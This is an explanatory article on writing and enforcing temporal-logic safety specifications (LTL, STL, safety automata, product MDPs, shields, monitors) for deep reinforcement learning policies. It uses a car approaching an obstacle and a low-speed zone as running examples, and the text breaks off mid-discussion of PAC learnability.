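# Temporal-logic safety specifications for deep reinforcement learning, and why they are hard to check from images

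## What is a safety specification for a learned policy?

A safety specification is an exact statement of what a system must never do, written so that a recorded run either violates it or does not. Engineers have long written such statements for circuits and software. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also applied them to neural network controllers that learned to drive, fly or handle objects by trial and error.

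Reinforcement learning is the standard form of learning by trial and error. At each time step, an agent chooses an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. The policy is the function that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it to increase the expected total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

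The usual mathematical model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid with a southwest wind. From one cell, the action "north" takes the drone to the next cell north with probability p, and diagonally into a building with probability 1 − p.

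An MDP policy chooses actions based on the state. In practice, a policy often receives only an observation that depends on the state, and the model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Two different states can produce the same observation, so a good policy may also need to use earlier observations. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for POMDPs is hard or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm handles every case.

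### A car and its camera

The state of a car driving towards a stationary obstacle can be described by two numbers, the gap to the obstacle in metres and the speed in metres per second. In each one-second step, the gap shrinks by the current speed, and the policy changes the speed by anything from −5 to +2 m/s, but the speed never falls below zero. With a reward added, this is a complete but crude MDP. However, the policy receives only a camera image instead of the two numbers, and in an image a large obstacle far away can look much like a small one close by.

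Suppose the car starts with a gap of 30 m at 10 m/s, holds its speed for one second and then brakes as hard as it can. It goes through the states (30, 10), (20, 10), (10, 5), (5, 0) and stays in the last one. This sequence of states is called a trace. If the car holds its speed for one second longer, the trace is (30, 10), (20, 10), (10, 10), (0, 5), and the car hits the obstacle.

Rules are easier to write about named facts than about raw numbers. A proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step. For the car, *collision* means that the gap is zero or less, and *slow* means that the speed is at most 5 m/s. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of the field by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), defines the labelling function as a map L: S → 2^AP, which assigns to each state in S the set of propositions from the list AP that are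 true there. For example, L(20, 10) is the empty set, L(10, 5) is {*slow*} and L(0, 5) is {*collision*, *slow*}. A specification defines a set of acceptable traces, and a policy satisfies it if every trace the policy can produce is in that set.

The labelling function takes a state as input, but the car's policy receives only an image. A rule may also concern more than one step. "After a low-speed sign, stay slow until the zone ends" needs two further propositions, *sign* and *end*, and a state that also records where the signs stand. Whether 8 m/s breaks this rule depends on what the car passed earlier.

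### Penalties, cost limits and "never"

Penalizing collisions in reinforcement learning does not forbid them, because a policy can offset the penalty with other rewards. Suppose a car earns 10 for arriving early, 4 for arriving late and −100 for a collision, and that early arrival always carries some risk. A hurried policy that collides in one run out of twenty earns 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. A careful policy that always arrives late earns 4, so even perfect training selects the hurried policy. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the collision rate at which the two policies earn the same from about one in 18 runs to about one in 168, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

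That calculation also makes the method look better than it is, because it assumes that training finds the best policy. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions even when it acts on its best current knowledge, and that during training it must try actions to learn what they do.

Many researchers keep safety separate from the reward by using a constrained MDP. A second signal, the cost, counts undesirable events, and training maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost of a run within a budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examines benchmark tasks in which a run lasts up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. If each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost, a car can speed for 25 steps in every run and stay within the budget.

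Averaging over runs loosens the requirement further. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, although one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They then tested policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, in nine combinations of algorithm and task. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

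The measurements are a less clear example than the made-up case, because eight of the nine combinations also exceeded the budget on average. The ninth met the budget on average, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst-tenth cost was 139. It had also nearly stopped doing its task, with a return of 2.9, while three other algorithms reached about 25. Each figure comes from only one to four training runs.

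Cost limits can come closer to expressing "never". *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies a limit at each step, so that a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another, but the limit is still on the mean cost. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses "never enter the unsafe region" as a bound that the largest cost along a run must satisfy with probability 1. This condition is right for the car's collision rule but not enough by itself for the low-speed zone, because a cost computed from the current gap and speed does not depend on whether the car has passed the sign.

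A cumulative limit can even imply a bound on the probability of violation, if the designer chooses the costs for that purpose. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a construction for runs of T + 1 steps. Each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), and each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1). The total over a run is then the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and the probability of having any unsafe step cannot be larger than that. (Discounting later costs, as most algorithms do, adds a small error.)

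A policy that meets the cost limit also meets the probability bound, but the converse is false. For example, a policy that enters the unsafe region with probability δ/2 and then stays there for ten steps meets the probability bound but exceeds the cost limit.

A low probability of collision does not guarantee that a car will never collide. If the car has a 1-in-1,000 chance of colliding in each run, independently of the others, it has about a 63% chance of at least one collision in a thousand runs. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an event with a very low probability at any time will happen eventually, given enough time, so they usually state probabilistic guarantees over a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

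### Safety and liveness

"The car never collides" and "the car eventually arrives" are both requirements on whole traces, but they differ in how evidence can confirm or refute them. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes this difference. It treats every run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run stops.

- A property P is a **safety property** if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In symbols: if σ is not in P, then there is a finite beginning α of σ such that αβ is outside P for every infinite sequence β.
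- A property P is a **liveness property** if every finite beginning can still turn out well. In symbols: for every finite sequence α there is an infinite sequence β such that αβ is in P.

The finite beginning in the first definition is called a bad prefix. For the collision rule, the four states (30, 10), (20, 10), (10, 10), (0, 5) form a bad prefix, because any trace that begins with them contains a collision. Every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, so the violation occurs at an identifiable point after finitely many steps.

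By contrast, no finite period of observation is enough to establish that a car has violated "eventually arrives". A car that stands still forever does violate it, but one that has stood still for an hour may still set off and arrive later.

The definitions cover all sequences of states, including those that the brakes cannot produce. At (10, 10) the car can no longer avoid a collision, since the gap will be zero one second later whatever the policy does. But (30, 10), (20, 10), (10, 10) is not a bad prefix of the collision rule, because the definitions allow any state to come next. With the logic alone, we can detect the violation only at impact. To detect it earlier, we need a model of how the car moves.

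Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because any 30 minutes without arrival is a bad prefix. Other rules mix the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the low-speed zone example, "stay slow until the zone ends" is pure safety if it only forbids driving fast before the end. If it also requires the car to reach the end, it is a mixture, because a car that parks inside the zone forever violates the rule and no finite observation reveals this.

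*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a logic in which a rule is true after a finite prefix of a run if every continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and undecided otherwise. "The car never collides" can only be false or undecided, so it remains undecided even after a thousand hours without a collision. "No collision in the first 60 seconds" becomes true after 60 seconds without a collision. Some rules stay undecided after every finite prefix, which makes a monitor useless for them. The paper's example is "every request is eventually acknowledged".

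### Training, enforcing, proving and monitoring

Developers can apply a written safety specification at several stages of a policy's development and use, and the guarantees differ considerably between stages.

Training on the rule means using it to generate or shape the learning signal, for instance by giving a reward when the trace satisfies the rule. The rule can describe behaviour over many steps that a hand-written reward would capture badly. The trained policy tends to comply, but compliance is not guaranteed on any particular run, for the same reasons that penalties in general do not guarantee it.

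A shield, a component placed between the policy and the environment, enforces the rule by blocking actions while the policy runs. In state (20, 10), the action "hold speed" leads to (10, 10), where it is too late to brake, so the shield would forbid it and allow only actions that still let the car stop in time. If the shield's model covers everything the environment can do and a safe action exists at the start, the shield prevents violations both during and after training, however bad the policy is. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, which matters for a car with a camera.

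A policy can be proved to satisfy its specification before deployment, without being changed. Manganaris and colleagues frame the task as showing that, from every initial state in some set, the network and its environment together produce only traces that satisfy the specification. For the car, the claim might be that no run starting with a gap of 30 to 60 m and a speed of at most 10 m/s ever contains a collision. Unlike testing, such a proof covers runs that nobody has tried. It too depends on the model of the environment, and the computation becomes hard as systems grow. Falsification, the search for a single run that violates the specification, is much easier and finds real faults, but failing to find such a run does not prove that the policy satisfies the specification.

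Monitoring is the least demanding way to use a specification. A program checks the rule against the trace during the run and raises an alarm if the rule is violated, so that a person or a fallback controller can step in. This requires no analysis of the network, so it scales to systems for which proof is infeasible, but its guarantee covers only the run in progress. A monitor that waits for a bad prefix reports a collision only after it has happened. Manganaris and colleagues therefore distinguish predictive monitors, which forecast the next part of the trace and warn of upcoming violations. Their warnings are only as good as the forecast. Both kinds of monitor depend on knowing which propositions are true at each step, and on the road the car can determine this only from its images.

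## How is a safety rule written in temporal logic?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for rules about the order of events. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, and researchers now also use it for learned policies. An LTL formula combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two operators for time, X ("next") and U ("until"). It is true or false at each step of an infinite trace, where a step is the set of propositions that hold at that moment. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition, which derives the truth of a formula from the truth of its parts:

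- A proposition p is true at step i if it belongs to the set at step i.
- ¬φ is true at step i if φ is false there, and φ ∧ ψ is true if both parts are.
- X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1.

The other common operators are abbreviations. "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way. F φ, "eventually φ", stands for ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is always true. G φ, "always φ", stands for ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. The car's collision rule is G ¬*collision*, and "the car eventually arrives" is F *arrived*.

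### The rule for the low-speed zone

Write z for *sign* (the car is passing a zone-start sign), s for *slow* and e for *end* (the car is passing a zone-end sign). The rule from the previous section becomes

G(z → (s W e)).

At every step, if the car is passing a start sign, it must be slow (s) from then on until it passes an end sign (e), or forever if it never passes one. The operator W is called "weak until", and s W e abbreviates (s U e) ∨ G s. The ordinary until, s U e, would also require the car to pass an end sign eventually, which is a liveness requirement. With weak until, the rule is purely a safety property, and a car that parks inside the zone forever complies.

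The formula also settles two details that the English sentence leaves open. The car must already be slow at the step when it passes the start sign, but it need not be slow when it passes the end sign. A car that reaches the start sign at 10 m/s violates the rule even if it brakes to 5 m/s one second later. The formula G(z → X(s W e)) would allow the car that second to brake. Which version is right depends on the traffic law.

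The syntax of a formula is sometimes enough to show that it expresses a safety property. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) use a fragment that allows "not" only directly before a proposition and replaces U with "release", written R. The formula e R φ means that φ must hold up to and including the step where e first holds, or forever if e never does. The zone rule, s W e, can be written in this fragment as e R (s ∨ e). Every formula in the fragment expresses a safety property, but so do some formulas outside it. For example, (s U e) ∨ G s contains U but is equivalent to s W e.

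### A safety automaton with three states

A program that checks the zone rule during a run does not need to store the whole trace. It only needs to know whether the car is outside a zone, inside one, or has already broken the rule. A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that keeps this record. It starts in the state *outside*, reads one set of propositions per step and moves as follows:

| Current state | What holds at this step | Next state |
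|---|---|---|
| outside | no z, or e | outside |
| outside | z and s, no e | inside |
| outside | z, but neither s nor e | violated |
| inside | e | outside |
| inside | s, no e | inside |
| inside | neither s nor e | violated |
| violated | anything | violated |

Here are two runs of the car, with the automaton's state after each step. In both, the car passes the start sign at step 1.

| Step | Good run | Automaton | Bad run | Automaton |
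|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m/s, { } | outside | 10 m/s, { } | outside |
| 1 | 5 m/s, {z, s} | inside | 5 m/s, {z, s} | inside |
| 2 | 4 m/s, {s} | inside | 5 m/s, {s} | inside |
| 3 | 5 m/s, {s} | inside | 7 m/s, { } | violated |
| 4 | 7 m/s, {e} | outside | 5 m/s, {s} | violated |
| 5 | 9 m/s, { } | outside | 7 m/s, {e} | violated |

The rule permits 7 m/s at the end sign, as in step 4 of the good run, but not inside the zone, as in step 3 of the bad run. The bad run still violates the rule despite slowing down at step 4, because its first four steps already form a bad prefix.

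Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state that every safety formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the formula's bad prefixes. "Deterministic" means that each combination of state and input leads to exactly one next state. The automaton can be far larger than the formula. For example, the rule "whenever p holds, q must hold exactly ten steps later" needs little more than ten X operators, but the automaton's states must record whether p held at each of the last ten steps. This takes 2^10 = 1,024 states, plus one for the violation.

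### The product of environment and automaton

A policy's next action may have to depend on the past. Suppose two roads merge, and only one has a start sign before the junction. Cars that passed the sign must stay slow, but the others need not. On the shared stretch, a car from each road can have the same position and speed. A memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, has to treat them alike, so it either breaks the rule with one car or slows the other unnecessarily. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) state in *RECREG* that, for rules more complex than "never enter this set of states", a memoryless policy may miss the required safety level or sacrifice reward to reach it.

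The remedy is to add the automaton's state to the environment's state. The result is the product MDP, whose states are pairs (x, q) of an environment state x and an automaton state q. When the policy takes an action, the environment moves from x to some x′ with its usual probability, and the automaton reads the propositions that hold in x′:

P⊗((x, q), a, (x′, q′)) = P(x, a, x′) if q′ = Δ(q, L(x′)), and 0 otherwise.

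Here L is the labelling function and Δ is the automaton's transition table. The two cars at the junction are now in different product states, (x, *inside*) and (x, *outside*), so a memoryless policy on the product can treat them differently.

The rule also becomes simpler. A run violates G(z → (s W e)) exactly when the product reaches a pair whose second part is *violated*, so the probability of satisfying the rule is one minus the probability of ever reaching such a pair. The same is true of every safety formula, so a method that can handle "never reach a bad state" can handle all of them if the product is small enough. The product has three times as many states as the environment for the zone rule, and 1,025 times as many for the ten-step rule. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the time needed to compute these probabilities grows polynomially with the size of the product.

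Rules outside the safety class need other automata. If a finite run can confirm a rule, as with "the car eventually arrives", the automaton can recognise these confirming runs, called good prefixes, instead of bad prefixes. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses good prefixes for one class of rules and bad prefixes for another. A rule such as "visit both offices again and again, forever" has neither kind of prefix. For such rules, Manganaris and colleagues describe the Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if the trace takes it through an accepting state infinitely often.

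The construction depends on the labelling function at every step, and some labelling errors persist because the automaton has memory. If a system misses the start sign once, the automaton stays in *outside* for the whole zone, and later speed readings don't correct the error.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

LTL treats a gap of 1.9 m and a gap of 0.1 m alike if both make the same proposition false. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 for rules about real-valued quantities. Its basic statements compare a function of the state with a threshold, as in gap ≥ 2, and each temporal operator has a time interval. "The gap is at least 2 m now and for the next 3 steps" is written G_[0,3](gap ≥ 2).

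As well as true or false, STL assigns a robustness value ρ to a trace. The rules for computing it mirror the logic:

- For a comparison μ ≥ c, ρ is the margin μ − c.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- G over an interval takes the smallest value in that interval, and F takes the largest.

Suppose the gaps now and over the next three steps are 9, 6, 3.5 and 2.4 m. The margins over 2 m are 7, 4, 1.5 and 0.4 m, so ρ, the smallest margin, is 0.4 m. If the last gap were 1.7 m, ρ would be −0.3 m and the trace would violate the rule. The value of ρ also shows how much measurement error is tolerable. When ρ is 0.4 m, the rule holds as long as each measured gap is off by less than 0.4 m.

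*Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) uses this number to validate robots. A search for failures can also use it, since a run with ρ = 0.4 is closer to a violation than one with ρ = 3. But the minimum reflects only the smallest margin in a run, so four gaps of 2.4 m in a row have the same robustness as the sequence above, although the car spends much longer near the limit.

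Units also cause a problem when a rule combines different quantities. Suppose the rule also requires a speed of at most 5 m/s and the car drives at 4.8. The speed margin is 0.2 m/s, which is numerically smaller than the gap margin of 0.4, so the combined robustness is 0.2. In kilometres per hour the speed margin is 0.72, so the combined robustness becomes 0.4. The change of units does not affect whether the trace satisfies the rule, but an optimiser that tries to raise the robustness would work on the gap instead of the speed.

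### Rules with a probability

If sensors or other drivers behave randomly, there may be no policy that satisfies a rule on every run. A probabilistic specification therefore attaches a probability threshold to a formula. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write P≥λ(φ) to mean that the policy produces a trace that satisfies φ with probability at least λ. On the product MDP, "violation within 20 steps has probability at most 1%" is written P≤0.01(F≤20 *violated*).

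For a known finite model and a fixed policy π, a short recursion computes this probability. Let v_k(x, q) be the probability of a violation within k steps from the product state (x, q). It is 1 for every k if q is *violated*. For all other states, v_0 = 0 and

v_{k+1}(x, q) = Σ P_π(x′ | x) · v_k(x′, Δ(q, L(x′))),

where the sum runs over all next states x′ and P_π(x′ | x) is the probability of moving from x to x′ under the policy. After 20 rounds, one compares v_20 at the starting state with 0.01. Taking the minimum over actions in each round gives the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve.

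*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) gives two reasons for a limit such as 20 steps: a violation is nearly certain in the long run, and the paper's learned model is only an approximation. But a bound over a window that moves with the car is a weak guarantee. If the car has a 0.05% chance of violating its rule at each step, the chance within the next 20 steps is always just below 1%, yet over a run of 1,000 steps it is 39%. A bound meant for a whole journey must specify the journey's length.

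Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about the model by estimating a set of possible transition probabilities from data and requiring the threshold to hold for every member of the set. The result therefore involves two probabilities, the chosen confidence that the set contains the true model and the maximum probability of a violation if it does.

### Which formalism suits which task?

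LTL can describe any order of events, but it cannot express some properties that require counting. For example, no LTL formula expresses "p holds at every second step, and may or may not hold in between", though an automaton that alternates between two states can check it easily. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore state their method for regular safety properties, a larger class than the properties LTL safety formulas can express. A safety property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise its bad prefixes.

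Runs in reinforcement learning usually end, so many researchers use LTL on finite traces (LTLf). It has the same syntax as LTL, but some formulas change their meaning. For example, G F p means that p holds infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it means that p holds at the last step. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) points out that a finite run can therefore violate a formula that only an infinite run could violate under LTL. X φ ("next φ") is also usually defined as false at the last step, so a run that ends at the start sign violates G(z → X s), however slowly the car was moving.

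| Formalism | What it expresses | What it lacks | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | order of events, safety and liveness | margins, some forms of counting | training and shields via automata, proofs on discrete models |
| LTLf | order of events in runs that end | behaviour without end | rewards for episodes, learning rules from examples |
| Safety automaton | every regular safety property | liveness, margins | shields, monitors, product MDPs |
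| STL | thresholds, deadlines, margins | a simple translation to automata | monitoring, search for failures, training on robustness |
| Reach-avoid rule | reach region A, stay out of region B | longer sequences, unless combined | proofs by reachability analysis |

Manganaris and colleagues find that methods for proving policies correct trade off the range of rules they can check against the size of the systems they can handle. Methods that accept nearly any temporal formula first divide the environment into finitely many discrete states, and the number of states grows very quickly. Reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach, works on larger continuous systems but mostly for reach-avoid rules. Methods based on certificate functions scale better still but are typically limited to "stay inside this set" or "settle near this point".

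During training, automata can generate rewards for LTL rules, whereas methods for continuous-time STL mostly use the robustness value or a stored part of the past. All these logics assume that something supplies the true propositions or signals. For camera images, researchers have developed variants whose propositions concern detected objects or a network's internal encoding of an image.

### Exact and still wrong

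An engineer who turns "after a low-speed sign, stay slow until the zone ends" into a formula could easily write z → (s W e), leaving out G because the English sentence has no word for "always". Without G, the formula checks for the sign only at the first step of the trace. A car that starts anywhere else satisfies it whatever the car does later, including in the bad run in the table above. A shield built from this formula would never block such a car, and a verifier would correctly prove that any policy starting away from the sign satisfies the formula.

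Leaving out a necessary G was the most common mistake that Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found in *Little Tricky Logic* when they asked people to translate English into LTL. Every question had at least one answer with this mistake, where the G was missing either from the whole formula or from a part of it. Students who had taken classes on LTL got 47% of their translations wrong, and so did a smaller group a year later. The 29 researchers who already knew LTL got 28% wrong. Reading formulas was easier, with error rates between 15% and 24%, but half of the first group of students and nine of the eleven in the second mistook U for the weak until.

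Reviewing a finished formula is not a reliable safeguard either. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge whether every plan that satisfied a given STL specification would win a game of capture the flag on a grid. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, which made them miss specifications that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but there were only 13 of them.

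In a follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), participants used active learning, and in one condition they also received feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the active-learning conditions and one without active learning. Participants in both studies had to work out which plans a formula permits, as a safety reviewer must, and this is harder than only saying what the formula means.

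Software can help people write these formulas by showing examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) writes the critical driving scenarios of an international standard in STL, using a tool that displays what a draft formula means and generates example signals for it. The researchers had a background in logic and still found the tool useful for noticing where a draft differed from what they intended.

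Language models make similar mistakes when they translate requirements. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements without examples. Some of the incorrect formulas were valid LTL but had the wrong meaning. One required an output at the very moment the system entered a mode, which the requirement did not. Current models are much stronger, so the success rate is out of date, but this type of error has not disappeared. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the errors in its failed translations. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, in 23 it could be true even though the requirement was violated, and in 18 it lacked a temporal operator. Some cases may overlap because a formula could contain several errors.

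Some of this is avoidable. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts small language models to valid LTL syntax and gives them similar solved examples. Using both together tended to improve the correctness of the formulas' meaning the most. Measuring that improvement requires a reference formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), for instance, uses the software library Spot to test whether the generated formula and the reference accept the same traces. An engineer with a new requirement has no reference, and an ambiguous requirement may have more than one defensible formula.

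### Learning and refining a specification

A single run is easier to judge than a formula, so in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), a program writes the formula and the user only labels runs as acceptable or not. The program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with the labels so far. It picks two, constructs a run that satisfies only one of them, and asks the user to label it. Each answer eliminates at least one formula from the list.

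For the zone rule, the program might compare z → (s W e) with G(z → (s W e)) by showing the user a run in which the car starts before the sign, passes it slowly and then speeds up inside the zone. If the user rejects the run, the program discards the formula without G, which accepts the run because it checks the rule only at the first step. A run that ends inside the zone with the car still slow would distinguish W from U, because U requires e to occur eventually.

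In Roy and Huang's example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. Their program found this rule after 16 labels with one hint in plain language, and after 20 without the hint. Across 36 target formulas, it always found the right one when it compared all remaining candidates, up to 5.1 million. This took an average of 6.2 labels beyond an initial sample of ten runs, or 2.5 if the environment limited which runs were possible.

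However, these labels came from a simulated user who knew the correct formula. A real user makes mistakes, and a single wrong label removes the correct formula from the list. The correct formula must also be within the size limit and use only propositions the program already has. Rules can also be learned from recorded behaviour, without asking a user for labels. But Manganaris and colleagues consider extracting rules from the full STL grammar intractable for now, because the number of possible formulas is immense and observed behaviour alone does little to narrow the search.

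A rule can also be correct but too coarse to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, give the example of an agent that must cross a building with nine rooms by way of a middle region. Part of that region is a trap from which the agent cannot escape, so an agent that has met the first half of its task may be unable to complete the second. Their system, AutoSpec, works on tasks that consist of reach-avoid steps. When training fails on a step, it examines sampled runs and tries four changes in turn:

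- It shrinks the target region to the part that the agent has reached, and removes states that led to danger from the safe region.
- It adds an intermediate goal.
- It cuts starting states from which the agent failed. This is the change that excludes the trap.
- It adds a different route to the target.

AutoSpec keeps the first change that raises the success rate above a chosen threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so the changes cannot weaken the original rule. They therefore cannot relax a rule that is too strict, and they are not guaranteed to correct one that is too lax. If the original formula lacks its G, a refined version may still allow the car to speed through the zone.

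## Does training on a temporal-logic rule make a policy obey it?

A temporal-logic formula judges a whole trace, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at each step. A designer could pay the policy once, at the end of each run, if the trace satisfies the formula. That reward would depend on the entire past, whereas standard algorithms assume that a reward depends only on the current state and action. Most researchers therefore generate the reward from the formula's automaton. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual recipe:

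1. Translate the formula into an automaton.
2. Form the product of the environment and this automaton.
3. Attach rewards to the product's transitions so that the expected total roughly equals the probability that the automaton accepts the run.
4. Train a policy on the product with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The product can be huge, but the training program doesn't have to build it. As Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL*, the program only has to update the automaton's current state at each step, using the propositions that hold.

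### From the zone rule to a reward

Rewarding the car for every step without a violation of the zone rule would teach it to park, because a parked car never breaks the rule. The formula therefore needs a destination as well:

G(z → (s W e)) ∧ F *arrived*.

Suppose a run ends when the car arrives or breaks the rule. The automaton then needs one new state, *done*, which it enters if the car arrives without having broken the rule. The reward is 1 for entering *done* and 0 for every other transition. A run's total reward is therefore 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the average total reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula.

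Discounting breaks this equality. Most algorithms multiply a reward received after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Suppose one policy reaches the goal after 50 steps and satisfies the formula in 95% of runs, while a slower policy takes 100 steps and always satisfies it. With γ = 0.99, the faster policy earns 0.95 × 0.99^50 ≈ 0.57 and the slower one 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so training would select the policy that breaks the rule in one run out of twenty. The slower policy earns more only if γ is above about 0.999.

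One remedy is eventual discounting, which discounts only visits to accepting states, not the steps between them. Each policy's expected return then equals its probability of satisfying the formula, 0.95 or 1. However, a policy that takes a million steps to arrive also has an expected return of 1, so the reward no longer favors policies that get the car there sooner.

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that outputs a reward on each transition, and the automaton with *done* is a simple example. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. Because the training program has access to the machine, it can reuse each step of experience by computing what reward it would have earned in every other machine state. Driving at 7 m/s past a given point is a violation in the *inside* state but harmless in the *outside* state, and the policy can learn both from one pass.

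The designer can also add rewards for partial progress, but these may change which policy is best. If the machine gives a reward of 0.1 whenever the car leaves a zone without a violation, a car that circles through the same zone forever can collect more reward than one that arrives.

### Rules that never finish

Some formulas have no final transition to reward. For example, F G *slow* ("eventually stay slow forever") lets the car drive fast for any finite time first. An ordinary Büchi automaton for such a rule may be nondeterministic, meaning one input can lead to several next states. It accepts a trace if some sequence of choices succeeds, but in a random environment the right choice can depend on events that have not happened yet. Deterministic Rabin automata avoid this problem, but their size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

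*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) instead uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). An LDBA has an initial part and a deterministic accepting part, which contains all the accepting states. It moves from the first part to the second by a jump that reads no input.

For F G *slow*, the automaton stays in its initial state until it jumps to the accepting state *committed*. A slow step then keeps it in *committed*, and a fast step sends it permanently to a dead state. The policy gets the jump as an extra action and receives a reward for each step in *committed*. It loses all later rewards if it jumps before a stretch of motorway and gets none if it never jumps, so training can teach it when to jump.

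The task "visit both offices again and again" has two accepting conditions, one per office. If every visit to either office earned a reward, the robot could keep earning rewards by staying in one of them. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logics*, prevent this by keeping a list of the conditions that can still earn a reward. Meeting a condition removes it from the list. When the list is empty, the method refills it with every condition except the one just met.

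### What the convergence theorems assume

For environments with finitely many states, Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that training on the LDBA reward converges to a policy with the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a different combination of rewards and discounts. Such guarantees depend on several conditions:

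- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the policy observes the state.
- The automaton receives the correct propositions at every step.
- The learner tries every action in every product state infinitely often. This includes the actions that break the rule.
- The discount factor and similar settings are close enough to their limits.

The last condition is hard to check. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) states that, for a suitable reward, the expected total approaches the satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1. In the example above, γ = 0.999 was about enough, but that figure depended on the two policies' speeds and failure rates, which a learner does not know in advance. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes such rewards as proxies that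 match the formula only in a limit that training cannot reach. The construction of the reward can also be wrong. According to the same paper, researchers published the first reward of this type in 2014, and others found counterexamples to it in 2019.

Even if all the conditions hold and training is perfect, the best possible policy on an icy road may still break the rule in 40% of runs.

Little of this applies to a deep network. The car's gap and speed can take infinitely many values, so no learner can visit every state even once. The network has to generalise from the states it has seen, and an update that improves its output for one state can worsen it for another. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore claim only empirical success for continuous states. In their deep-learning paper, they train a separate set of networks for each automaton state and report near-perfect success rates on pole-balancing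 and Mars rover tasks. With a camera, the first condition also fails because the policy no longer observes the state.

### Why "always not p" cannot be learned with a guarantee

The convergence theorems apply to infinite training. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked what a learner can guarantee after finitely many samples. They used a standard criterion called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which requires the learner to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The learner must do this in every environment, and the number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

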